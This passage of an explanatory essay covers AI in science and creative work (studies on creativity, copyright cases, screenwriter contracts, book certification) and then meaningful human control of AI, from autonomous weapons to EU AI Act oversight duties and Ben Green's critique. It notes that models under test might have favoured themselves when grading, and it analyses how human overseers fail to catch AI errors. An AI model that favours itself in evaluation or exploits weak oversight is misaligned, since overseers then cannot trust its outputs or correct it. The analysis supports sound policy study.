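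All of this could soon be out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44% no longer held and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings that no longer held concerned failures of ability, such as inventing references, while those that lasted mostly concerned models' preferences and judgement. This is some reason to expect scientists' judgement to remain useful for longer than their calculations, but planning a career around that would be risky.

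Scientists may also need practice at calculating to develop judgement. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, teaching them the techniques and giving them an original result. Supervisors can still assign these problems as exercises, but solving them now has little research value. If physicists learn to recognise a good problem by working through many ordinary ones, students who delegate that work may never learn to do so. Nobody has tested this possibility, but such a loss may be the most serious form of never-skilling that natural science faces.

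### Rules on authorship, disclosure and grants

Journals and funders already have rules about AI. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers should document their use of one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted similar rules that May, and mathematicians have since proposed similar ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has limited AI-written grant applications since September 2025.

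| Rule | Loss it addresses | How well it can be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| A journal will not list an AI as an author | Authorship, by making named people answer for the work | Easily for the list of names, but editors cannot see who had the ideas |
| Authors must disclose their use of AI | Authorship, by letting readers see what the people did | Poorly, because it relies on honesty |
| The NIH does not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas | Authorship of the proposed research | Poorly, because officials have to infer AI use from the text |
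| An investigator may submit at most six NIH applications a year | None directly, though it protects reviewers' time and other applicants' chances | Easily, by counting |

*TheoPhysEval* shows how the two journal rules work in practice. It names the people who drafted the paper and are accountable for its text. It also discloses that AI agents, including three of the models under test, wrote code for the evaluation, analysed results and helped prepare the manuscript. The disclosure alerts readers to the possibility that these models favoured themselves, though they had little room to do so because the grading compared numerical answers.

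The ban on AI authors does not require a person to have supplied the main idea. A chemist who gets her hypothesis from an AI and lists only herself as author has obeyed it. Only disclosure would reveal where the idea came from, and she has a reason to omit the disclosure if she expects reviewers to think less of her paper. *Nature* also exempts AI copy-editing from disclosure, and it is hard to say when polishing a paragraph becomes rewriting it. Hao and colleagues concede that their method misses AI use that authors don't mention.

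The NIH acted after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. If it finds after making an award that AI substantially developed the application, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold money or end the grant. Applicants may still use AI for limited help.

AI-written text is hard to detect reliably enough to justify such penalties. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applications break the rule, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 800 applications correctly and 180 wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. The text also doesn't reliably show who had the idea. An applicant could take an idea from a chatbot and write the application without AI, while another might have her own idea but use AI to write it up because her English is weak. Interviews would test originality better but, like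 oral examinations in mathematics, would take far more staff time.

None of these rules protects the range of questions people study or the number of places for junior scientists. Spending more on AI in general could worsen the narrowing by increasing the rewards for moving to data-rich subjects. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth criticises funders and policymakers for treating AI as a "magic accelerant". Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago's summary of their work, calls for systems "tuned to surprise".

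A funder could pursue the same aim by paying for measurements in neglected subjects. The AlphaFold result suggests that scientists will move towards a subject once good data exist, though easily obtained predictions for millions of proteins may attract more people than a few expensive field surveys. To test this, a funder could list 40 data-poor topics, pay for new measurements on 20 chosen at random, and count the research groups working on each of the 40 topics five years later.

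## Creative work, from originality to contracts and copyright

Scientists who use AI tend to publish more papers on a narrower range of topics. Similarly, experiments with fiction have found that ideas from AI can improve each writer's story while making the stories more alike. Writers and artists also sell their work, so most of the safeguards they have proposed concern who gets paid and who counts as the author.

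### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the UK write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. The topic was an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly split the writers into three groups: 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Nobody could paste an idea into their story. A separate group of 600 then rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

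The raters judged each story's novelty and its "usefulness", meaning whether it suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty (about a third of a point) and 9.0% higher on usefulness (just under half a point) than stories people wrote alone. When writers could get only one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%.

Less creative writers gained the most. Before the task, everyone took a standard creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people who did badly on it, access to five AI ideas raised their stories' ratings by 10.7% for novelty, 11.5% for usefulness, and as much as 26.6% for how well written they were. Their stories became about as good as those of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas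 improved the best stories.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity much as Hao and colleagues did for scientific papers, by comparing each story with the average of the other stories in its group. Stories by writers with access to AI were closer to their group's average, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer does better by taking AI ideas, but if most writers do, readers have less variety to choose from.

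The design may exaggerate the similarity. Everyone who wrote about the sea got ideas from the same fixed instruction to GPT-4. A novelist who described her own characters to a chatbot would probably get ideas less like other people's. The participants were also not professional writers, and an eight-sentence story leaves little room to move away from a three-sentence idea.

Later work suggests the pattern extends beyond short stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a study in which novice designers produced less varied designs with the image generator Midjourney than with a simple image search or no aid. They often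 copied visual elements from the AI's pictures.

### Memory and ownership in the MIT essay study

Doshi and Hauser did not test whether their writers could still write a good story afterwards without AI. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, comes closer. Kosmyna's team had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains as they wrote.

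The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

In a final session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for this session, so about nine switched in each direction. One or two unusual people could change a result from a group that small.

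Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that some of the study's results should be interpreted more conservatively. They criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. The brain recordings from the earlier sessions are also weak evidence of harm, because lower brain activity during an assisted task doesn't show that a person's abilities have weakened.

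The findings on memory and ownership are easier to interpret. People who take sentences from ChatGPT have less reason to think about them, and may fairly feel that the essay is not entirely theirs. They can lose authorship in this way without losing any skill.

### Whether creative ability declines

None of these experiments shows a lasting loss of creative ability. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 people short creative tasks, with or without AI help, and then tested everyone unaided. They concluded that AI can make people more creative while they use it but may hinder them afterwards. Like most of the trials with students, this one measured the effect soon after the help ended.

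*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), by Qinghan Liu and colleagues, followed people for longer. The researchers gave 61 college students creative tasks over a week and let some of the students use ChatGPT. Those students did better while they had it. Without it, on the seventh day and in a follow-up after 30 days, their creativity returned to its original level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

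If that result holds up, AI may have a lasting effect on which ideas occur to people without making them less able to produce ideas. But a month-long study of 61 students is weak evidence, especially about a screenwriter who has used AI every day for five years. A better test would randomly assign working writers to draft with or without AI for a year, then have them all write something unaided for judges who don't know who had used AI. The trial would be expensive, and the judges would often disagree, because creative work has no standard measure like the adenoma detection rate.

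### Human authorship in US copyright

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and sell a work for a limited time. In the United States, the author must be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by applying to register a picture and listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025.

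Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) rests on the wording of the Copyright Act. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's spouse and children can exercise some of the rights after the author dies. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine.

The court did not decide whether building and running the system could make Thaler himself the author. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that he had given up that argument by naming the machine as the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026. Knobbe Martens writes that this refusal essentially applies the principle nationwide, but that overstates its effect, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*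 (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

Artists who use AI are more likely to ask how much they must do themselves to hold copyright than to want a machine named as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addresses that question, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The Office concluded that people who only write prompts do not control the output of current tools enough to be its authors. But people can own what they add themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the result, a creative arrangement of AI images, or changes they make afterwards.

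### An image made with 624 prompts

Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows how the Office divides a work into parts. Allen made it with Midjourney, and it won first prize in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Office refused his application to register the whole picture in his own name, and he sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the government's side.

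| Part of the work | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|
| Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, describing the subject, style, tone, colours and composition | The prompts supplied ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the effort involved is irrelevant |
| He chose one picture from the sets Midjourney offered, then one of its variations | Approving a result does not make someone its author |
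| Midjourney produced the chosen image | No person wrote or drew it, so he must exclude it from his claim |
| He used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details | He added new creative work, which he could register |
| He enlarged the picture with another AI program | The Office did not take this into account |

The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the image that Midjourney had made, but he declined. If he had accepted, a company that sold posters of the original Midjourney image would not have infringed his copyright, because he would have had no rights in it. If the company had copied the finished picture, he could have sued, but only over the parts he had changed.

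The dispute is mainly about control. The government compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector may have worked hard and had good taste, but the artist painted the picture. Allen argues that the image expressed his own conception. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he also argues that the picture had won a state competition, so the Office could not dismiss it as "garden variety". The government replies that it never questioned the picture's originality, only who had created it.

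Photography provides a better argument for Allen. A camera also forms the image, yet in 1884 the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and light. But those choices determined what appeared in the photograph. With Midjourney, the same prompt could produce many different pictures, and Allen had to keep trying until he got one he liked.

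Using one's own picture as the input may not be enough to make an AI-generated image eligible for copyright registration. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* describes a 2023 decision about *SURYAST*, an image whose applicant supplied his own photograph and chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style. The Copyright Office refused to register the image because the AI had determined how to combine the photograph and the style.

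Newer tools weaken the Office's argument. The Office says in its brief that Allen's case does not concern models from 2025 onwards that let people edit an image by describing changes in ordinary language. An artist can tell such a model to lower one figure's arm and make her dress red, and may get exactly that. The artist would then have much more control than Allen did, though the Office could still say that the artist was giving directions to someone else. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported in July that Allen was still waiting for a ruling.

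### The Beijing Internet Court's different answer

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised Li as the author of a picture of a young woman that he had made by prompting the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had posted the picture online, and Liu, a blogger, removed the watermark and used it to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li had expressed his own aesthetic judgement by choosing and arranging the prompts, adjusting the settings and revising the results. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70.

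The Chinese court agreed with American courts that an AI cannot be an author, but disagreed with the Copyright Office about whether prompts can make a person the author. Allen's 624 attempts would have helped him in Beijing as evidence of his creative choices, but the Copyright Office considers them irrelevant. Other Chinese courts do not have to follow the Beijing decision.

The American rule does more than the Beijing court's to encourage people to keep drawing, because an illustrator who repaints half of an AI image by hand owns more of it than one who stops at the prompt. But the incentive is weak. Allen made his picture and entered it in a competition before the Copyright Office had told him what he could own, and many people make pictures with no plan to enforce any rights. An artist could also make just enough changes to have something to register. The Beijing court treats prompting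 as creative work in its own right, so its rule rewards people for getting good at prompting instead.

### The screenwriters' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won some of the first contract terms on the subject. Harvard Law School's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers expected studios to generate scripts with AI and then hire people only to revise them, for much less than studios pay for an original script.

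WGA's *Know Your Rights* lists the terms on AI that the Guild won. AI does not count as a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. A company must tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI. It cannot require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the company consents and they follow its policies. The Guild also reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

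Suppose a studio generates a thriller script with AI and hires a writer, Marta, to fix it. Without these terms, the studio could offer her a rewrite fee and count the AI script as source material when deciding credits. Under the contract, it has to treat her as the first writer and pay her accordingly. The AI script also cannot disqualify her from "separated rights", certain rights in original work that writers keep after selling a script. So the studio saves little on her fee by starting with AI.

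The agreement that took effect in May 2026 keeps all of this and adds a rule about training. According to the WGA's summary (2026), companies that license scripts, or films based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot block the licence, and the company does not have to pay writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The contract runs until May 2030, which is a long time given how quickly AI is improving.

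The 2023 contract terms may have worked. The Guild has met with every major studio to discuss the studio's use of AI, as the contract requires. The Guild's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the Guild had seen no evidence of studios using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it. But nobody can tell how much of this is due to the contract, because AI scripts may not have been good enough for the studios to want them. The Guild also depends partly on what the companies choose to tell it.

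Copyright gives studios another reason to hire writers. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, which lets them stop others from copying a film's story and dialogue. If AI wrote the script, they might have no copyright in it. A studio could reduce the problem by having a person rewrite the script thoroughly, but the contract would then require it to pay that person as the first writer. The contract and the copyright rule are therefore stronger together than either would be alone.

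Both give writers some protection against losing their skills, because a writer who is paid for first drafts gets to practise writing them. But Marta, who receives a first writer's fee, started from an AI script and did not have to invent the plot. The contract mainly protects income and credit. It does not stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts, and a writer who gets permission to use ChatGPT can have it draft every scene.

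Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) compares the different choices made by the other Hollywood unions. The actors' union won a bargaining process for cases where a producer wants to use an AI-generated performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise play. The directors' agreement reinforces directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and requires employers to fund a programme to improve their skills. Of these terms, only the programme deals directly with skill, but it is meant to help directors adapt to AI and may do nothing to preserve their ability to work without it.

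### Certifying books as human-written

Novelists mostly work without a union contract, so they depend more on readers wanting books written by people. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" certification. An author registers a book and signs an agreement stating that a person wrote the text. The author can then put the Guild's logo on the cover, and readers can look up the book in a public database. Using AI to check spelling or do research does not disqualify a book.

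The certification helps readers who care about authorship find human-written books. It could also protect skills if enough readers buy certified books to keep their authors writing. But its definition of human authorship covers only the words on the page. A novelist who discusses her plot with a chatbot for weeks and then writes every sentence herself might sincerely consider the book human-written, even though the AI influenced its story as much as GPT-4 influenced the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. If many novelists worked this way, certified books could still become more alike.

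### When people hide their use of AI

All of these rules, like journals' rules on authorship, depend at some point on people admitting that they used AI. Allen's application to the Copyright Office did not mention AI. The Office found out because the picture had received national press coverage after winning the prize. It examines about half a million applications a year, so an unknown artist who left out the same information would probably get the registration.

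A false registration can still fail later. If the artist sues someone for copying, the defendant can ask to see sketches and earlier versions, and a court can invalidate the registration if she knowingly claimed work that wasn't hers. The risk is greatest for valuable works, because people rarely go to court over pictures that earn nothing. Copyright may therefore deter a film studio from hiding its use of AI but have almost no effect on someone who sells cheap prints online.

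The screenwriters' contract is easier to evade. A studio executive could get a plot from an AI, retype it as notes and claim it as her own idea when giving it to a writer. The writer would have no way of knowing that the company owed him a disclosure. A writer could also use AI without the company's consent and submit the result as his own work. The Guild can punish violations it discovers, but an executive or writer who commits one has no reason to report it.

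The Authors Guild relies on the author's signed promise. It can withdraw the logo from an author who lied, and fear of public embarrassment will deter some authors. But the Guild cannot reliably identify AI-written prose, and the more readers value the logo, the more a dishonest author gains by using it.

Readers' attitudes increase the temptation to hide AI use. After rating the stories, readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment learned which writers had used AI. They gave those writers at least 25% less credit for owning their stories than they gave those who had written alone. Most still considered writing with AI ethical and a creative act, but thought authors should disclose it. Authors who do so may therefore lose some credit they would have kept by staying quiet.

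These measures fail to protect credit and income when people hide their use of AI, because those people take money and recognition meant for people who did the work themselves. Hidden use does less to weaken the measures' effect on skill, since an author who writes her own books to earn the logo still gets the practice even if a rival cheats. But if cheating becomes common enough to make the logo worthless, she loses her financial reason to keep writing without AI.

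### H-AGO and questions for blocked writers

*H-AGO* (Shabista and Gupta, 2026), a paper by two independent researchers, proposes protecting creative ability directly, with an AI writing assistant that would track how well people come up with ideas on their own and give them less help if they got worse at it.

The assistant would monitor a writer's typing and heart rhythm. If she had been working steadily for more than five minutes with few pauses, it would treat her as absorbed in her work and stay silent. If she stopped for more than 30 seconds, kept deleting text or repeatedly asked for help, it would treat her as stuck and ask a single question of fewer than 20 words. A filter would block anything that was not a question. For example, a writer who couldn't find an ending might be asked "What does your protagonist fear most?", whereas an ordinary chatbot might supply an ending. The assistant's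 limits are stricter than those of the tutor in the Turkish trial, which could give a student the next step.

The system would also schedule sessions without AI and use them to calculate a Creative Capacity Index:

*CCI* = α*D* + β*F* + γ*S*

Here *D* measures the number, variety and novelty of the writer's ideas, *F* measures how often she becomes absorbed in her work, and *S* is her confidence in her own creativity. The Greek letters are weights, for which Shabista and Gupta give no values. If the index fell by more than 5%, the system would make her work alone for 15% longer before it helped. If it rose by more than 5%, she would get help sooner.

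The index could rise while a writer's ideas got worse. Suppose all three scores are out of 100, with the ideas score (*D*) weighted 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. A writer starts with 60 for ideas, 40 for absorption and 60 for confidence, which gives an index of 55. A month later, her ideas score has fallen to 58, but absorption has risen to 56. Her index is now 58, an increase of more than 5%, so the system relaxes its limits although the ability it is supposed to protect has declined.

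Scores on short tests of ability also vary by chance. One optional test gives people 60 seconds to list uses for a common object. Someone who thinks of eight uses one week and seven the next has dropped by 12.5%, perhaps because the second object was less familiar. A system that responded to every such change would often restrict people for no good reason. Averaging several weeks of results would help, but the system would then take longer to detect a real decline.

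Shabista and Gupta admit that the system cannot stop users from turning it off or using other AI tools. Using another tool could even improve a writer's score. The system treats a lack of help requests as a sign of absorption, and if a writer skips the question about her confidence, it estimates her answer partly from how often she asks for help. A writer who steadily copied out text from another chatbot would make no requests and pause little, so she might appear to be doing well. The researchers hope that showing people their scores and adding game-like rewards will keep them using the system. That might work for people who already want to practise, but it probably won't for a writer with a deadline.

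Nobody has tested H-AGO. Shabista and Gupta hypothesize that people who use it will score 15 to 25% higher on unaided ideas than people with constant access to AI. They plan a four-week trial in which 30 to 40 adults write short stories with H-AGO, with constant access to AI, or with no AI. The group without AI would show whether H-AGO is any better than writing alone. But with about a dozen people in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, which is larger than any of the gains from guided AI use that Contractor and Reyes found among learners.

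## Meaningful human control, from weapons to the EU AI Act

Screenwriters and novelists can mostly decide for themselves how much of their work to give to AI. In some other fields the law requires a person to stay involved, because a machine's mistake could leave someone without an income or kill them. Many of the ideas about what that person must be able to do come from the debate over autonomous weapons.

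### The campaign over autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control". The British government had promised parliament that people would always control its weapons. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document described an unmanned aircraft that could find a target with its own sensors and fire without human approval. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the aircraft correctly assessed the laws of war.

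A person would still have chosen where to send that aircraft and what it should look for, which is human control in a loose sense. Article 36 did not think this was enough. It wanted the operator and the planners to know what was in the target area, why the system had suggested a particular target, and what the weapon would do there. It also wanted a person to have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack to be accountable for the result.

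The group applied these requirements to each individual attack. If a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and surroundings, one approval at the start doesn't give a person meaningful control over the later ones. Some weapons already fire automatically, such as ship-mounted systems that shoot down missiles. Their defenders argue that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and decides where and for how long to switch it on. Article 36 complained that British doctrine did not define how narrow those limits had to be.

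The phrase soon spread without the words "individual attacks". The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that people were using it for control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions or over single attacks. A government could therefore promise meaningful human control and mean only that its officers had approved the weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a person with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to help an injured neighbour but be unable to leave the house. The process that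 keeps them inside is their own, but it does not respond to reasons well enough to make them responsible for staying there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt the theory's two conditions to it.

The first condition, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must be disposed to give a different answer if the facts or the reasons were different, not just give the right answer in the cases people happen to have tried. The philosophers' example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

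The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash because she earlier chose to drink. With an autonomous system, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as an engineer or a manager.

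The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. An automated car, for example, should follow traffic laws even if its owner would rather speed. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers could apply it more easily. Meeting both conditions makes someone responsible for what a system does, but the system can still do something terrible. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her.

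The account also differs from Article 36's in that it does not always require a person to start each attack. Some scholars insist on a human decision close to the moment of attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance. But they doubt that, without much better training, commanders who follow the procedures will understand a new weapon well enough or feel responsible for what it does.

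### An officer who approves every decision

The two conditions also apply outside war. Suppose Anneli, a public official, used to decide about ten claims for disability benefit a day. Five years ago her office introduced an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision, and she now approves 240 recommendations a day, or one every two minutes. No decision takes effect without her approval. But the rules have changed since she last worked through a claim herself, and she can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

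One claimant has multiple sclerosis. Her symptoms come and go, so she cannot hold a job, and the law entitles her to the benefit. The system recommends a refusal because she went to hospital only twice last year. It has learned to treat few hospital visits as a sign of good health, but she lives 90 km from the nearest hospital. Anneli approves the refusal.

The system fails the tracking condition here. The legislature pays the benefit because some people cannot work, but the system responds to something else that usually accompanies an inability to work. Anneli could have made up for this by recognising the mistake, but she was unable to, so adding her to the process did not make it more responsive to the relevant reasons.

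The decision fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. Anneli knows that people will blame her for a wrongful refusal, but she doesn't understand the system. Its engineers know that it handles unusual illnesses badly, but they assume that she catches the mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

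Suppose the head of the office understands the system's weaknesses, knows that she is answerable for them, and keeps using it to save money. The tracing condition is met, although Anneli is no more competent than before. The theory therefore requires somebody to understand the system well enough to prevent harm, but it does not require everyone who approves decisions to be skilled. Anneli's signature may hide the fact that nobody has that understanding.

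### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but it applies a similar idea to civilian systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a public benefit, a job or a loan. They do not include systems that prove theorems or write novels, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not their part in science or art.

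The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lists what a provider must enable the system's overseers to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it would mean for Anneli |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it reads few hospital visits as good health |
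| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she will tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can see why it recommended refusing a claim |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a claim that it would refuse |
| Intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar | She can halt it if it starts refusing everyone from one town |

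These requirements vary with the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

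The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Anneli's office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the office had reason to think that the system endangered people's health, safety or rights, it would have to stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it was using AI on their cases.

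On a strict reading, the office would break Article 26, because Anneli is no longer competent to judge a claim. It would then have to restore her skill or replace her with someone who has it. But neither article defines competence, sets a minimum time for each decision or requires practice without AI. The office could send her on a half-day course, point to the override button and say it had complied. A regulator would need to decide how much competence is enough.

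The provision on automation bias is weaker still. Anneli can know that people trust machines too much and still have only two minutes for each claim. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In Anneli's case, the context includes her employer's daily quota. The paper also points out that awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether Anneli received a warning, but not whether she still has it in mind late in the day.

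None of these duties applies yet, so nobody can say whether the Act improves oversight in practice. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for listed uses such as Anneli's take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, on 2 August 2028. An amending law postponed both sets of rules, the first of which had been due in August 2026. Under the transitional rule in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties will apply to many systems already on the market by then only if those systems later change.

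### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often cannot tell the two apart.

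His second argument is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives false reassurance. Suppose journalists discover how Anneli's system treats people with multiple sclerosis. The office can reply that a trained official makes every final decision. This reply makes a faulty system look acceptable and moves the blame from the people who bought and built it to Anneli, who had the least power to fix it. Without the rule, the office might have had to show that the system was good enough to use at all.

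Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question. If it wanted to rely on human overseers, it would need evidence that they could oversee the algorithm effectively. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Anneli's office might, for example, give 20 officers old claims whose recommendations contained known mistakes and count how many they caught. If they caught few, the office could not count their approval as a safeguard.

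Experiments on people working with AI support Green's first argument. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though still better than people without AI. Against the same baseline, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was the stronger of the two and better when the person was, perhaps because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. It also did worse on tasks where people had to make a decision, like Anneli's, while tasks where they had to create something showed signs of a gain.

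This is strong evidence against assuming that human involvement always makes a system safer. It is weaker evidence about the oversight that the Act requires, because the experiments measured average performance on many kinds of task. An overseer required by the Act may approve thousands of harmless decisions and still be worth having because she stops a single disastrous one, which would barely change the average.

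### Replies in defence of oversight

Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and testing, and Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. Green worries about what agencies and voters will conclude from the presence of an overseer, so this reply addresses the concern only if regulators enforce the other requirements as firmly as oversight.

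Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend human judgement. They accept that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control, since the person may lack the understanding, time or alertness to intervene. But they argue that experienced people notice things that no set of rules can capture. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully attack, but miss a reason to spare him that any decent officer would see. In their simpler example, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and nothing further happens because a guard looks at the footage and sees that he has no weapon.

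The guard's example is convincing because he can check the answer by looking. Wood and Rebera's more general argument is weaker. They say that engineers would probably have built these human abilities into machines already if the abilities could be written down as rules. But current AI systems learn many things from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so a machine may still be able to learn a skill that people cannot put into words. Their case for keeping people involved also depends on the quality of those people, and they want training that develops character and judgement as well as technical knowledge.

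Others accept that people oversee AI badly and blame the conditions under which they do it. Mitchell and colleagues collected safeguards from earlier research on automation and added some of their own. Several would suit Anneli's office:

- She records her own decision on some claims before seeing the system's, so that its answer cannot influence hers.
- The office plants known errors among the recommendations and checks whether she catches them. If she misses too many, she gets a break or more training.
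- She alternates between working with the system and working without it.
- The office drops her daily target and rewards careful review.

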